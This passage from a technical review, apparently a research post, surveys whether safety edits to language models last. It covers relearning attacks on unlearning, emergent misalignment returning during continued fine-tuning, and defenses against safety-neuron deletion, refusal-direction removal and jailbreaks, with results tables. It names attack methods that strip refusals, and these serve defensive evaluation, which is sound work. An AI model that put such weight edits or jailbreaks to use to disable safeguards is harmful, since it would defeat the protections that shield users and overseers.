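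A control experiment supports this explanation. Removing 32 middle-ranked or random directions instead of the dominant ones let cybersecurity accuracy return to about 37%, no better than CIR without MCU. The number of directions removed can also matter. In biology, removing only two led to 36.7% accuracy after relearning, worse than without MCU, while removing 4 to 32 led to 24% to 26%. The experiments didn't cover jailbreaks or quantisation, so the method could still fail against either.

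These results also reveal a weakness in the mean PCA distance, which uses only the two strongest directions in each layer. The most durable changes may lie in the minor components, so the distance may be small even when an edit is durable.

### Return by another route

Further training can also bring back a behaviour by a different mechanism. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to find 20 features that controlled misaligned behaviour. Steering the original model with these features made it misbehave, and steering a misaligned model in the opposite direction made it behave better.

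Fine-tuning included a penalty for any movement of these features in the harmful direction, compared with the original model. If a harmful feature had an activation of 2 in the original model and 5 in the fine-tuned model, the penalty was (5 − 2)² = 9. If its activation fell to 1, there was no penalty.

After one pass through the training data, the strongest penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of the incoherence and still reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%. The models continued to give bad financial advice, as they were trained to. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training on the same data, broader misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties.

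Misalignment also returned when the later layers were frozen, so its return doesn't require those layers to learn a way around the blocked features. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those from the original model while the new model wrote its answer removed the misalignment, so the cause must be at or before that layer. This test can't identify the features responsible, because it replaces everything the model computes there. A second search gave more direct evidence by finding new features at layer 20 that could control the misbehaviour. Blocking these and the original set kept misalignment lower during long training.

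This test is harder than a brief relearning attack because the harmful training never stopped, and the model may have newly learned some of the returning behaviour. The test still matters for an edit that removes a known direction or set of neurons, because the edit blocks one mechanism and later training could build another.

A fix that appears to last can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on alternating phases of bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another phase of bad advice, so the fix appeared to last.

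However, the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's weights that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. The turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in the later ones, so looking for it can't replace testing the model's behaviour. The study covers only one model and mainly one dataset, but it suggests that harmful and harmless training examples should match in length and format, or the test may measure the wrong thing.

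### Attempts to make an edit last

Metamorphosis Representation Projection (MRP) tries to destroy harmful information instead of hiding it. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) describes finding a subspace of the activations that carries the unwanted data, then training projection matrices that remove it at selected layers. Projection is irreversible because it maps different vectors to the same result. For example, a projection that keeps the first entry of a vector and sets the second to zero turns both (4, 3) and (4, −7) into (4, 0), and no later calculation on that vector can recover the original.

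The paper reports that MRP resists relearning and handles successive removal requests, with little effect on other abilities. Its argument from irreversibility is weaker than it sounds, because the projection destroys information in one activation but may leave the weights that produced it intact. Further training could cause earlier layers to write the information along a direction that the projection does not affect, much as misalignment came to rely on new features in BLOCK-EM. Someone who holds the weights could also replace the projection matrices.

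Two other methods leave the harmful ability in place and make refusal harder to remove. They respond to the finding that deleting a small set of neurons can switch off a model's refusals. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to refuse harmful requests while its main safety neurons are switched off, so it has to learn to refuse without them. On harmless requests, the neurons stay on and the model learns to match the original model's answers. The method uses about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless examples.

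The group tested it on ten models with 313 harmful requests. For each trained model, they searched again for the neurons behind refusal and deleted them. Deletion produced between 80 and 279 successful attacks per model before training, and between 1 and 44 afterwards. Llama 3 8B fell from 261 to 1, but Qwen 2.5 14B fell only from 270 to 44. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, removing more neurons didn't help the attacker. Harmful compliance stayed below 6%, and at a deletion rate of 10% the model could no longer write meaningful text. The effect on ability varied, with GSM8K accuracy rising from 73.6% to 79.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 but falling from 33.2% to 26.5% in Gemma 7B.

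In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) apply the same idea more gradually. They first delete the most important safety neurons and train the model to prefer safe answers, then delete more as training continues. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of the original safety neurons. They then restore the deleted neurons, so the finished model has both its original support for refusal and the support it developed during training.

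The table shows the effect on four models. The first two attacks change the model, and their columns give StrongREJECT scores. The last column gives the average success rate across ten types of jailbreak.

| Model | Safety neurons deleted | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
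| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

The method was designed to resist neuron deletion, but it also improved resistance to jailbreaks and to removal of the refusal direction, which is encouraging. Protection was still uneven, as deleting neurons chosen in a second way gave scores of 0.44 on Qwen and 0.37 on Llama 3.2 3B, and two types of jailbreak worked on Qwen about 58% of the time. Over-refusal on the XSTest benchmark hardly changed, but this is a weak test because the training data included 150 XSTest prompts.

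Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested circuit breakers, which reroute harmful activations, on Llama 3 8B. These did slightly better against jailbreaks, which succeeded 16.1% of the time. But under the second method of neuron deletion, the model with circuit breakers scored 0.79, almost as high as the undefended model's 0.84, while Addition by Subtraction scored 0.03, so a model that resists jailbreak prompts may still be vulnerable to changes in its weights.

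Both papers exclude attackers who fine-tune the model. This is a serious gap, because spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't remove the knowledge or skill behind a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues damaged that ability by pruning, but even their models recovered much of it after training on 30 harmful examples.

### Open weights and hosted models

If a company hosts a model and accepts only prompts, outsiders can't fine-tune it, delete neurons or change its activations. Suppression may then be enough if it withstands unseen jailbreaks and many repeated attempts. The company should test the compressed version if it serves one. Tests that change the weights are still worthwhile because they can reveal suppressed behaviour that an untried prompt might trigger.

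If the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, it needs to test the model after both harmless and harmful fine-tuning. It still has some control, because it can screen the training data, limit the amount of training and test each new checkpoint before deploying it. BLOCK-EM's results suggest that the fine-tuning tests should cover the longest training run the company allows, since a safeguard that holds for one pass through the data may fail later.

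A developer who releases the weights gives up those controls. Outsiders can combine fine-tuning, compression and direct edits, and can keep trying after a failure. The developer then needs to run all five tests, repeating the harmful fine-tuning with more examples and steps. Jiang and colleagues note that enough harmful training eventually breaks any small open model, so the useful result is how much training that takes. Even if a model has truly lost some hazardous knowledge, someone with the right documents can teach it again. If the unedited checkpoint is already public, an attacker can use that instead.
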